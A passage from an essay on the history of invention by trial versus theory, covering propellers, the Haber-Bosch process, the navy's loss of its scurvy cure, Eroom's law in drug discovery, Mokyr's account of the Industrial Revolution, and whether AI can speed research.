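so a wing with twice the ratio has half as much of it. The Wrights had found by trial that long, narrow wings are better. Prandtl's theory explained why and gave a minimum for this kind of drag that no change of shape could beat, much as Carnot had given a maximum for engines. It came about fifteen years after the first flight.

Propellers were harder because each part of a blade moves at a different speed, through air that the rest of the propeller has already disturbed. The theories of the time could not predict performance accurately enough for designers to rely on them, so William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, starting with 48 designs. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they systematically varied the features that define a blade's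 shape, along with the air speed and rotation speed.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, made these tests a central case in his book *What engineers know and how they know it* (1990). He treated the systematic variation of factors as a method in its own right for collecting design data that no theory can supply. Smeaton had used the same method. Durand and Lesley knew far more physics than Smeaton did, but that knowledge still couldn't replace propeller tests.

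Theory did make the tests more useful. Two propellers of the same shape behave in nearly the same way if they have the same value of

V / (n · D)

where V is the speed of the air, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. Suppose a nine-foot propeller turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 150 feet per second. A three-foot model turning at the same rate in a wind of 50 feet per second has the same value, 0.67, so one test on the model covers both. Smeaton had warned that models can mislead, and he delayed publishing for years until he had tried his conclusions on full-size mills. Durand and Lesley had a rule for when a model should match the real thing, though they still checked. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, set measurements from aircraft beside those from similar models.

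Engineers also use experiments to judge theories, sometimes to find out how well they work as design tools rather than whether they are true. Vincenti (2001) discusses such tests in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*. A true theory can still be of little use to a designer if nobody can solve its equations for a real propeller.

### When theory began to lead

People built working mills, engines and aircraft before they had an adequate theory of them, and found good settings for existing designs by trial and error. The larger gains in mill wheels and engines came when someone could explain where power was being lost and designed a machine that avoided the loss.

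| Technology | Measured by systematic trial | Adequate theory | Early designs led by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water power | Smeaton, 1752–53 | Borda, 1767 | Poncelet's wheel, 1825 |
| Heat engines | Smeaton, about 1770 | Carnot, 1824 | Diesel's engine, 1893–97 |
| Wings | The Wrights, 1901 | Kutta, Joukowski and Prandtl, 1902–18 | Aircraft of the 1920s |

Theory therefore led design mainly from the nineteenth century onwards, and in flight only from the twentieth, long after the scientific revolution. Newton's laws of motion, published in 1687, contain the mechanics needed to analyse a water wheel, yet Poncelet's wheel came 138 years later. Theory did influence practice before it led design. Koschnick used English book titles and patents to test the economic historian Joel Mokyr's account of the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that theoretical and practical works began to make each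 other more innovative around 1740. By then engineers were borrowing measurement, mathematics and questions to test from science, even where its answers were wrong.

Trial also remained necessary after theory began to guide design. Poncelet designed his wheel from a theory that had been adequate for 58 years, and Diesel designed his engine from one that had been adequate for about 70. Diesel then needed four more years of trials to make the engine run.

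## Trial and theory in chemistry and medicine

Engineers eventually learned to calculate most of the design of a turbine or wing before building it. In the search for catalysts and drugs, theory has helped chemists and companies decide where to look, but they have still mostly had to test large numbers of substances. Doctors have used some treatments for decades before anyone knew why they worked.

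### Ammonia

At the start of the twentieth century, chemists wanted to make ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, and ammonia breaks up again, until the two processes balance. Chemists can use thermodynamics, the science that grew out of Carnot's work on engines, to calculate how much ammonia the gas then contains. High pressure increases the amount, because four molecules of gas turn into two, which take up less room. High temperature reduces it, because the reaction gives off heat. But nitrogen molecules are very hard to split, so the reaction hardly happens in cool gas.

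A chemist therefore has to accept some heat and offset its effect with pressure. At about 550 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, ammonia can make up only about 0.08% of the gas. At 175 times that pressure, it can reach about 11%. No catalyst can raise these limits, because it helps ammonia break down as well as form.

Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, realized that a low yield would be acceptable if he removed the ammonia under pressure and sent the remaining gas back over the catalyst. According to the Catalysis Society of Japan (2023), he concluded that the process would work if he could build such a circulating reactor and find a much more active catalyst. He tried iron, then manganese and cerium, which worked better, and then heavier metals from the middle of the periodic table. In March 1909 he found that osmium powder made for electric lamps was extremely active, far more so than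 osmium he had prepared by another method. At 547 °C and 175 atmospheres, the gas leaving his reactor contained 8% ammonia, not far below the theoretical limit.

Haber had used thermodynamics to work out the conditions and to tell how much a better catalyst could still help. But thermodynamics could not have led him to osmium, let alone to one kind of osmium powder. Osmium was also too rare and expensive for a factory, so the chemical company BASF needed a cheaper catalyst.

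Alwin Mittasch led that search. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he suspected that the metal in the catalyst briefly combines with nitrogen to form a nitride, and he knew from earlier work that certain oxides help nitrides form. So his team tested metals mixed with oxides. Histories usually put the number of tests in the thousands, though the figures vary. The team found that iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides worked very well, and manufacturers still use catalysts based on that recipe. Mittasch's hypothesis narrowed the search, but his team still had to find the right mixture by testing.

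BASF also had to build a reactor that could survive these conditions. Its managers doubted that steel could withstand such pressures at red heat, but the engineer Carl Bosch told them he knew what the steel industry could do and the risk was worth taking. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, his test reactors often exploded until he designed one with a double tube in 1911. The first factory started up in September 1913, five and a half years after Haber approached the company.

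### How the navy lost a cure

Scurvy killed many sailors on long sea voyages. In 1747 the Scottish naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with the disease into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy, including vinegar, sea water, and oranges and lemons. The ship's fruit ran out after six days, but by then the pair who had eaten it had made a "staggering recovery", in the words of BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge*.

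The Royal Navy took more than forty years to act on this, even though, as Lloyd (1963) points out, Lind ran its largest hospital, at Haslar near Portsmouth. The navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and in 1799 it ordered all ships on foreign service to serve it. Each sailor got an ounce a day, with sugar, after two weeks at sea. Maciej Cegłowski, on his website Idle Words (2010), quotes hospital records showing that Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810.

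Nobody knew which ingredient in lemon juice prevented scurvy, and many people assumed it was the acid. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, and they grew in British colonies, so in the mid-nineteenth century the navy replaced lemons with limes. Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as lemon juice. The navy's lime juice was weaker still, because it had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and air and copper both destroy vitamin C. Secular Solstice's *Cycles Of Scurvy* concludes that by the 1870s most British ships had no protection against the disease. Hardly anyone noticed, because ships were faster and sailors ate better on land, so few men went without fresh food long enough to fall ill.

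Scurvy broke out on George Nares's British Arctic Expedition, which set off in 1875 (*The Lost Cure for Scurvy*, Neatorama, 2010), and it still threatened Robert Falcon Scott's men in Antarctica more than thirty years later. By then many doctors had stopped believing in citrus juice. They blamed poisons called ptomaines, which they thought bacteria produced in badly tinned meat. Scott's expeditions followed this theory, according to the website of the sailing ship Bark Europa.

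The ptomaine theory was wrong, but it fitted much of what explorers saw. Men who ate fresh meat stayed healthy, while men who lived on tinned food fell ill. This happened because fresh meat, especially liver and kidney, contains vitamin C, which the heat of canning largely destroys. Without the idea of a vitamin, the true explanation would have sounded far-fetched. In a passage quoted in *Rediscovering the cure for scurvy*, Cegłowski observes that it required a trace substance present in both limes and bear kidneys but absent from a cask of lime juice that had touched copper.

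Researchers rediscovered the cure partly by luck. In 1907 the Norwegians Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs on grain while studying a different disease, and the animals developed scurvy. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, like people, cannot. Researchers could now test foods on guinea pigs in weeks, without sending anyone to sea. In 1918 they tested the lime juice that British ships carried and found that it often gave no protection. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until 1932.

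Lind had tested fresh oranges and lemons. Each change the navy made afterwards created a new remedy that nobody had tested, but people kept trusting it because lemons had worked. Someone who knew about vitamin C could have seen which changes were safe. An explanation is therefore useful even to people who already have a cure, because it helps them keep the cure working when the supplier, the container or the voyage changes.

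But the navy could have found its mistake without an explanation. Researchers discovered that the lime juice was useless fourteen years before anyone identified vitamin C, because they could test it on an animal that gets scurvy for the same reason people do. The navy had lacked a good test as well as a theory, and drug companies often have the same problem.

### More tools and fewer drugs per dollar

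Modern drug research began with trial and error. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* describes how the German scientist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues made 900 compounds and tested them on rabbits infected with syphilis. Number 606 became Salvarsan, which doctors began to use widely in 1910. Researchers found the main classes of antibiotics by testing whether substances stopped bacteria from growing. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that they often didn't work out how a drug killed bacteria until years after regulators had approved it.

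The tools later improved. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as chemists in the early 1980s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and robots cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein to a tenth of what it had been.

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Other fields also show falling research productivity, but few have had such a long decline alongside such large improvements in their tools.

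Scannell and colleagues gave four main reasons. A new drug has to beat all the good older ones, most of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies got used to solving problems by spending more money. And the industry overrated brute force, expecting that testing more molecules against more proteins would yield more drugs that were safe and effective in people.

The first two reasons have little to do with how well scientists search. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell says that over 90% of American prescriptions are for drugs no longer protected by patents, up from about a third in 1994. Companies gain little from a slightly better blood-pressure pill, so they turn to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where earlier research failed. Part of the hundredfold fall therefore comes from past success, and another part comes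 from safety rules that few people would want to give up. In the 1950s, doctors could try new substances on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

The number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and has stayed roughly flat since. Regulators now approve about twice as many new drugs a year as they did before then. Many of these drugs are for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, where researchers know what has gone wrong and can reproduce it in a laboratory. It isn't clear how much of the earlier fall the brute-force problem explains, since all four causes acted at once.

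### Starting from an effect or from a target

As researchers moved to brute force, they also changed how they began their search. In phenotypic screening, they give substances to cells, animals or people and look for a useful effect, without needing to know how it comes about. In target-based discovery, they first choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that seems to play a part in the disease, and then look for a substance that acts on it. This is closer to first-principles design, but finding the drug still takes a long search.

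Two studies disagree about which approach has produced more first-in-class drugs, meaning drugs that work in a new way. David Swinney and Jason Anthony (2011) found that effects had led to more of the small-molecule drugs, the kind that chemists make and that usually come as pills. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, found that most first-in-class drugs had come from targets. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* sets out both results:

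| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found from a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without a target | 28 | 33 |
| Biologics, such as antibodies | 25 | 33 |

A few drugs in each study fit none of these groups.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies group the drugs. Researchers nearly always design biologics to act on a known target. If we count biologics as target-based, then 42 of the 75 drugs in Swinney and Anthony's list came from target-based discovery. Eder and colleagues define phenotypic screening narrowly. They count only 8 drugs under it and put another 25 in a separate group, where chemists weren't working from a target either but started from a compound already known to have an effect.

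The later study also covers five more years, which matters because a first-in-class drug can take 20 years or more from first idea to approval. Many drugs approved around 2000 began in laboratories that had never used target-based methods. Eder and colleagues reasonably argue that 2008 was too early to judge those methods.

Neither study shows which method gives better value for money, because both count successes and leave out failed projects. Swinney and Anthony point out that effect-based methods did well while the industry was concentrating on targets, which suggests these methods had a higher success rate, but nobody has counted the attempts.

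Researchers can know a drug's target without knowing why a patient is ill. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth records Scannell's view that many drugs act on several proteins at once, and that companies' explanations of their drugs' targets can turn out to be wrong even though the drugs work. For example, the accepted account of how lithium treats mood disorders has changed during Scannell's career. Because a target is a hypothesis about one part of a disease, a drug can hit its target perfectly and still fail if that part matters less than researchers thought.

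### Why a slightly better test is worth so much

Whether researchers begin with trial and error or with theory, they have to use cheap tests on proteins, cells or animals to choose the few candidate drugs they will try in people. The candidates that do best in these tests may not be the ones that help patients.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe this mathematically. Each candidate has a score on the cheap test, Y, and a true quality in patients, Q. Both follow a bell curve, and one unit is one standard deviation. The correlation between them, r, is the test's predictive validity. A test with r = 1 ranks candidates exactly as patients' results would, and one with r = 0 is no better than drawing lots. In symbols,

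Q = r · Y + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is everything that matters in patients but doesn't affect the test. Z is zero on average, even among candidates with high scores, so a candidate with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 3r.

Scannell and Bosley mostly calculate the chance that a chosen candidate will work. Their assumptions also lead to a simpler formula. If a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score,

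expected quality = r · M(N)

where M(N) is the average highest value in N random draws from the bell curve. M grows very slowly, because extreme values are so rare:

| Candidates tested | M(N) | Expected quality, r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

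Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates with r = 0.5. Its best-looking candidate has an expected quality of 1.62. Testing 10,000 candidates instead raises this to 1.93, while keeping to 1,000 but improving the test to r = 0.6 raises it to 1.94. So a change in the correlation that most biologists would hardly notice helps as much as testing ten times as many candidates. When the test is poor, the difference is far greater, and improving r from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as going from 1,000 candidates to a million.

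The drug industry may have been wrong to replace small numbers of tests in animals with large numbers of tests on isolated proteins. Around 1930 the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on mice infected with bacteria and found the first sulfa drug. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the drug company GSK ran 67 searches for antibiotics, each testing up to 500,000 compounds against proteins that bacteria need to survive. It found no broad-spectrum drug worth trying in people. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, says that many of the compounds that acted on isolated proteins probably couldn't get into living bacteria and stay there. Domagk avoided that problem by using infected mice. Test-tube experiments would also have missed his drug, because the dye had no effect on bacteria until the animal's body had broken it down.

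With made-up but plausible values of 0.8 for the mice and 0.2 for the proteins, the formula gives 2.20 for the best of 200 dyes and 1.06 for the best of 10 million compounds. If one compound in a thousand is good enough to help patients, the best dye has about a 10% chance of being one of them, and the best of the 10 million has about a 2% chance. Later researchers had a harder task, since they wanted drugs that killed many kinds of bacteria, but companies had found such drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods much like Domagk's.

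Stroke research shows how a test can fail even when researchers understand what causes the disease. By 2007, they had tried 97 drugs in stroke patients after promising results in animals, and only two had clearly worked. Tirilazad was one of the failures. Researchers typically gave it to animals 10 minutes after the stroke, but to patients in the trials after five hours.

A better test can also make progress possible in a stalled field. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in the laboratory, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. Ten years later, another team made a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copied itself reliably inside cells. Companies used it to develop drugs that now cure most patients. The shortened version left out much of the real virus but kept the parts those drugs attack.

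An important weakness of the model is that hardly anyone can measure r. Companies try only their most promising candidates in people, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have done. The values for Domagk's mice and GSK's proteins are guesses that fit the story. Scannell has also consulted on evaluating disease models, so he has had a commercial interest in persuading companies that such models matter. But the main result doesn't depend on knowing r exactly. Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results with distributions other than the bell curve.

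Scannell and Bosley also use the model to offer a hypothesis about why tests might get worse over time. A good test leads to good drugs, whose patents eventually run out. Companies then have little reason to work on that disease, so they stop using the test. A bad test finds nothing, so the disease remains untreated and researchers keep using the test because they have no better one. If they are right, this would help explain how research productivity could fall while almost every tool improved.

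### More candidates or better tests

An AI system that designs new molecules increases N, the number of candidates. If N rises tenfold and the tests stay the same, a company whose tests have r = 0.5 gains about 0.3 of a standard deviation. With r = 0.2, N has to rise about a thousandfold for the same gain. Designing molecules is therefore much more useful when a good test already exists than for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where researchers don't trust the tests they have.

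AI can also replace a laboratory test by predicting its result, so researchers can screen millions of molecules on a computer. But an AI that learns only from that test reproduces its faults. Scannell told Lubroth that an AI trained on data from bad disease models only produces wrong answers faster. Suppose the test has a predictive validity of 0.3, and the AI's predictions correlate with the test's results at 0.9. If the AI's own errors are random, its predictive validity is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The best of 10 million molecules screened this way has an expected quality of 1.43, lower than the 1.62 a company would get from 1,000 molecules and a laboratory test with a predictive validity of 0.5.

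A second AI model doesn't help much if it was trained on the same data, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes. Scannell and Bosley show that adding another test can even lower the chance of success when it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with results in patients. The formula also assumes that r is the same for every candidate, but an AI that searches very hard for the highest score may find strange molecules that do well only because of a flaw in the test.

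The formula may understate what AI can contribute because it treats candidates as random draws from a fixed pool. A good AI system could propose molecules that are better on average from the start, but only if it had learned something about what works in patients as well as in the test.

AI would do much more for drug research if it raised r. With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 helps as much as testing about 200,000 candidates with r still at 0.5. AI might do this by learning from human tissue, genetic records and the results of past trials, or by finding groups of patients whose illness has the same cause. There is already some evidence that knowledge of causes helps. Drug projects with support from human genetics have been about twice as likely to succeed as those without it, and the evidence is strongest where a fault in a single gene causes a condition very similar to the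 one the drug is meant to treat.

An AI can learn about drugs' effects in people from only about a thousand approved drugs, and new trials take years. In his essay on Eroom's law, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, mainly because of this shortage of data. In the interview he was more hopeful about companies that start with human data and use AI to get more out of it, because they can improve the test and increase the number of candidates together. Going from 1,000 candidates at r = 0.5 to 10,000 at r = 0.6 raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 2.31. Trials of AI-designed drugs are under way, but a success would not by itself show whether AI had improved the test or only supplied more molecules.

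Companies also have less reason to improve tests than to design molecules. They can patent a new molecule, but once a better test has led to a drug that works in an early trial, competitors can see which target the drug acts on and make their own drugs for that target without paying for the test. Academic researchers get little credit for the slow work of checking whether mice respond to drugs as patients do. Unless someone else funds that work, companies are likely to use AI mostly to produce more candidates, even where a better test would help patients more.

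## What the historical record does and does not show about AI

A sceptic can turn the history of mills, engines and drugs into an argument that AI-led progress will stall:

1. Invention without theory runs into diminishing returns.
2. Theory removed that limit, which is why progress has continued since the Industrial Revolution.
3. AI takes research back to searching without theory.
4. So progress led by AI will stall.

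If the argument is right, AI will raise the level of scientific output, perhaps by a lot, but not its long-run growth rate. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has made the fullest case for the two claims about history. The claim about AI needs separate evidence, because today's systems search very differently from the way an eighteenth-century millwright did.

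### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe or a technical drawing. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how nature behaves. A baker's recipe for bread is prescriptive. The fact that yeast is alive, feeds on sugar and gives off gas is propositional, and it belongs to what Mokyr calls the recipe's epistemic base, the knowledge of why it works. A baker can follow the recipe without knowing this, but one who knows it can guess, when the dough fails to rise, that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast.

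Mokyr (2007) writes in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth* that before the Industrial Revolution, people knew very little about why any of their techniques worked. They made iron without metallurgy and dyed cloth without organic chemistry. They still produced major inventions, including the printing press and the three-masted ship in the fifteenth century, but these settled into standard designs and then improved very little. A major invention needs many small improvements before people get the most out of it, and these are harder to make when nobody knows why the invention works. Inventors struggle to find the cause of a fault or adapt the device to a new use. They also waste effort on hopeless ideas. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) gives perpetual-motion machines and attempts to make gold by alchemy as examples.

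Average incomes in England and Sweden rose and fell between 1300 and 1700, with almost no lasting growth. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), Mokyr contrasts an economy where income per person grows by 0.2% a year with one where it grows by 1.5%. Income takes almost 350 years to double at the lower rate and 47 years at the higher one.

Mokyr thinks the Industrial Revolution could have ended like the earlier bursts. Britain might have switched from wool to cotton and from horses to inefficient steam engines, and then stopped. He credits the "Industrial Enlightenment" with preventing this. He uses the term for a growing belief that people could improve production through knowledge, together with the societies, books and letters that spread the knowledge. Leading scientists took on practical problems. The mathematician Leonhard Euler worked on ship design, and the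 chemist Antoine Lavoisier worked on street lighting. A new machine gave scientists something to explain, and their explanation helped engineers improve the machine, which raised new questions. In the growth equation, this is a rise in φ, the exponent that describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more.

Explanations can also persuade people to adopt a technique. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands, but he couldn't explain why. The Nobel Prize summary suggests that other doctors might have listened sooner if he could have shown them the bacteria.

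Mokyr doesn't think knowledge was enough by itself. Britain also had many artisans and engineers who could turn a drawing into a working machine, and a Parliament that made it harder for established interests to block change.

### The dispute about science and industry

Mokyr admits that timing is a problem for his account, because the main advances of 1760 to 1800 owed little to science. Other historians have pressed the point hard. Charles Gillispie wrote that the exchange between science and production in the eighteenth century "did not consist in the application of up-to-date theory". John Harris argued that French steelmaking fell behind partly because the French relied on scientists, whose advice was misleading at first and fairly useless later. Nathan Rosenberg and Derek Price thought that technology had mostly led science. *The Scientific Revolution, the Enlightenment, and the Industrial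 Revolution* (2017), from the history site Merchants and Mechanics, says that new technologies did not often draw on scientific advances until about 1870.

Mokyr replies that science mattered most after 1800, when it kept the Industrial Revolution going, and that propositional knowledge includes much more than scientific theory. Eighteenth-century researchers put much effort into counting, cataloguing and classifying things they could not explain. In 1718, for example, Henry Beighton published a table showing how wide a Newcomen engine's cylinder had to be to raise a given amount of water from a given depth. Engineers used such tables for decades before anyone had a theory of heat.

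Mokyr's broad definition of an epistemic base makes his account hard to test. If any reliable fact about nature counts, a historian can find an epistemic base behind almost any period of progress. The definition also weakens the sceptic's argument about AI. If Beighton's table widened the epistemic base of steam power, AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures must widen that of biology, even though they don't explain why proteins fold as they do. Mokyr's history therefore supports the claim that progress stops when people no longer add to what they reliably know about nature, and that explanations are an especially valuable part of that knowledge. It doesn't support the stronger claim that progress stops without explanations.

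Robert Allen, another economic historian, explains the Industrial Revolution mainly by prices. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that labour in Britain was expensive and coal was cheap. A coal-burning machine that replaced workers could pay for itself there even if it would have lost money in France, so British inventors had more reason to develop one. Engineers then improved the machines step by step until they used so little fuel that they were worth using in other countries too. If Allen is right, people with a strong incentive and not much theory kept improving their machines for about a century. Mokyr objects that such explanations take continuing technological change for granted. High wages may explain why somebody built a labour-saving machine, but not why improvements sped up in the nineteenth century instead of running out.

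Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda tested several explanations in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) by comparing English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew most in counties that began with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. This counts against Allen's explanation, although a comparison within England can't show why Britain industrialised before France. It also limits how much of the growth can be credited to theory, because the skilled workers, such as millwrights and clockmakers, learned their trades as apprentices.

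Few people doubt that theory mattered by the late nineteenth century, but even then it did not remove diminishing returns. Jones's estimate of φ for the American economy, −2, implies that discoveries have kept getting harder since the 1930s and that growth continued only because research effort kept rising. Theory probably made returns decline much more slowly than they otherwise would have, but nobody has an estimate of φ for 1600 to compare. *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, argues, with some reason, that the Nobel committee overstated its case when it described innovation-driven growth as "explained".

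### What patents add

Patents give researchers millions of cases to study, while the Industrial Revolution gives them only one. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, used patents to study when science helps inventors most.

They treat invention as a search through combinations of components, and expect science to matter more when changing one component alters how the others behave. Suppose a device has 20 features with two possible settings each. If the features don't affect one another, an inventor can find the best version in 21 tests by testing a starting design and then changing one feature at a time. If every feature affects every other, the best version could be any of 1,048,576 combinations, and changing one feature at a time will usually lead to a mediocre design that no single change can improve.

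Fleming and Sorenson suggest three ways in which science helps with such a search. It can lead inventors more directly to useful combinations, rule out dead ends and give them a reason to continue after failures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* has a case of each:

- Several companies spent millions of dollars on inkjet printing without making it reliable. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied how bubbles form in superheated liquids.
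- Lord Corporation was trying to make a damper from fluids that thicken in an electric field. An engineer calculated that even the best possible version would be impractical, so the company switched to fluids that respond to magnetic fields, which worked.
- David Wong of Eli Lilly kept working on a group of compounds that had already disappointed, because he had a theory of how brain cells reabsorb serotonin. One result was the antidepressant Prozac.

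To test the idea on a large scale, Fleming and Sorenson estimated coupling from how freely each of the US Patent Office's narrow categories of invention had combined with others in the past. A category that had appeared in 100 patents alongside 80 different partners would score 0.8, while one with only 5 partners in 100 patents would score 0.05, suggesting that its components work only in particular arrangements. They then checked whether each patent cited scientific papers and how often later patents cited it, a rough guide to its importance. Drawing on science helped most when an invention's components were highly coupled.

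Other patent studies fit this result. Watzinger, in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, compares patents within the same technology. Those that draw directly on scientific research are worth an average of 26% more than those with no link to science, and they are more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. *Leveraging scientific knowledge for technological inventions* covers almost 1.7 million American patents from 2001 to 2010 and finds that inventors use science more when they combine components in complex or novel ways. But Clancy, in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, notes that only a minority of new technologies rely on science directly. In much of technology, inventors seem to rely on what they already know and some trial and error.

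These are correlations, and companies that read scientific papers may also employ better inventors. The studies are also hard to apply to AI, because a citation doesn't show whether the inventor used an explanation from the paper or a table of measurements. So the patent studies are fairly good evidence that science helps invention, but they can't separate the value of explaining from the value of predicting.

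### Whether AI brings back blind search

The claim that AI takes research back to searching without theory is the least convincing part of the sceptic's argument. Newcomen could not have built a thousand engines to see which worked best, but an AI system can often test a design on a computer for a tiny fraction of the cost of building it, which makes trial and error far more productive. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, blind search can succeed even with tightly coupled components if people can produce variations cheaply and test them accurately. Thomas Edison tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, bulb shape and other features, and he had an excellent test in how long each light bulb stayed lit. In the 1980s, engineers could not predict how changes to a computer chip would affect its software, so they simulated the changes. The yearly improvement in microprocessors rose from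 35% to 55%.

Faster tests let blind search cover more possibilities, but there is still a limit. A computer that checks a million designs a second could test every combination of 20 features, each with two options, in about one second, but with 60 features it would need more than 36,000 years. Drug companies also found that extra candidates help little when the test is poor.

A blind search can only rule out each design that fails, but an AI model can improve its predictions with every trial, so it gradually builds something like a map of where the good designs are. Fleming and Sorenson likewise compared science to a map.

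Twenty years later, Sorenson (2024) explained in *Theory, Search, and Learning* that the comparison with a map is incomplete, because a causal theory shows why options should work as well as which ones. His example is GharPar, a company in Pakistan that offers salon treatments in customers' homes. Its founders expected to profit because customers would pay extra for home visits and trained staff would agree to make them. In a fuller version of the theory, customers pay extra because they want convenience and privacy, and the company can afford its staff if it trains them itself and stops them from leaving. Both versions predict the same profit, so as maps they are identical. But if costs rise, the fuller theory gives the founders a reason to check whether competitors are hiring their staff, which a model that only predicts profit would not.

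Relying on a theory also has drawbacks. Sorenson points out that people tend to look for evidence that supports the theory they already hold, and that a long chain of assumptions is hard to repair when it fails. He describes an exercise in which teams build the tallest tower they can out of dry spaghetti, with a marshmallow on top. Architects and engineers build towers about twice as high as other groups do. Kindergartners come next, while doctors, lawyers and people with business degrees do some of the worst. Sorenson suggests that the children do well because they try simple ideas and give them up easily. Parent's mistaken theory of the water wheel would have led engineers who trusted it to run their wheels too slowly. An AI system that works without a theory may do better than experts who rely on a bad one.

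Few AI systems in science work without theory. Most start from centuries of physics and chemistry that Newcomen didn't have. The start-up Mitra Chem, for example, builds thermodynamics, electrochemistry and the rules of crystal structure into the models it uses to design battery materials. The company reports that this has cut the time from laboratory to production by 90%. Researchers can also use AI to work on theory itself, as they already do when they ask it for proofs. If AI can also find explanations of nature, the comparison with blind search fails completely.

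### Surprises that never reach a theorist

C. P. Walker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (2026), draws a different lesson from Mokyr's account. Walker accepts that AI gives people much better access to existing knowledge. A battery engineer can now use results from materials science that would once have taken years of training to follow. But in Mokyr's account knowledge also moved from makers to theorists, and Walker doubts that AI will do much for this "return channel" unless people build institutions to support it.

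Engineers' failures can help scientists improve their theories. In 2020 engineers at a Toyota laboratory found that the solid material in their experimental batteries was failing in a way no theory had predicted, with pores forming at an internal boundary and causing cracks. Academics at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory of how such materials break down, and the engineers got better design rules from the new theory. This happened because the company, the university and a national laboratory had set up a joint project. Most companies have no such arrangement, and competition gives them good reasons to keep their failures secret.

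Walker thinks AI could make matters worse by separating people from the science behind their tools. When James Watt's engine wasted steam, he knew the machine well enough to rule out a bad seal or poor fuel and recognise a real puzzle. When an AI tool recommends a material that then fails, an engineer has a harder time finding the cause. It might be a gap in the theory, a mistake by the model, a badly made sample or a faulty sensor. If engineers can't tell which, they will probably discard the result and try the next recommendation.

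Walker proposes a system like the one doctors use to report unexpected reactions to drugs. AI tools would let users flag failed predictions, a central body would look for clusters, and researchers would investigate them. Walker also wants journals and funders to reward scientists who take up puzzles from industry. Walker thinks sharing data would help less, because the theorists and makers Mokyr describes exchanged problems as well as facts. In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies improved their prediction models by training them across 2.6 billion confidential data points without showing one another the data. That is impressive, but nobody in such a system sees a strange result and asks what caused it.

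The chemist Joseph Black had worked out the idea of latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting any hotter, by about 1762. That was before Watt began repairing his model engine, though Walker says that Watt's struggle with wasted steam drew Black's attention to the idea. No one has measured how often makers' unexpected findings reached theorists in the eighteenth century, or how often they do now, so it is hard to say whether this has become less common. The automated laboratories that AI companies are building could make it more common, since they record every failed experiment, but the companies decide whether outsiders see those records.

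The Nobel Prize summary draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history, that AI could strengthen the feedback between knowledge of how to do things and knowledge of why they work, and so speed up the growth of both. Mokyr argues that progress lasts when these two kinds of knowledge feed each other. His account is compatible with either outcome, because whether AI helps or hinders that feedback depends on how people use it.

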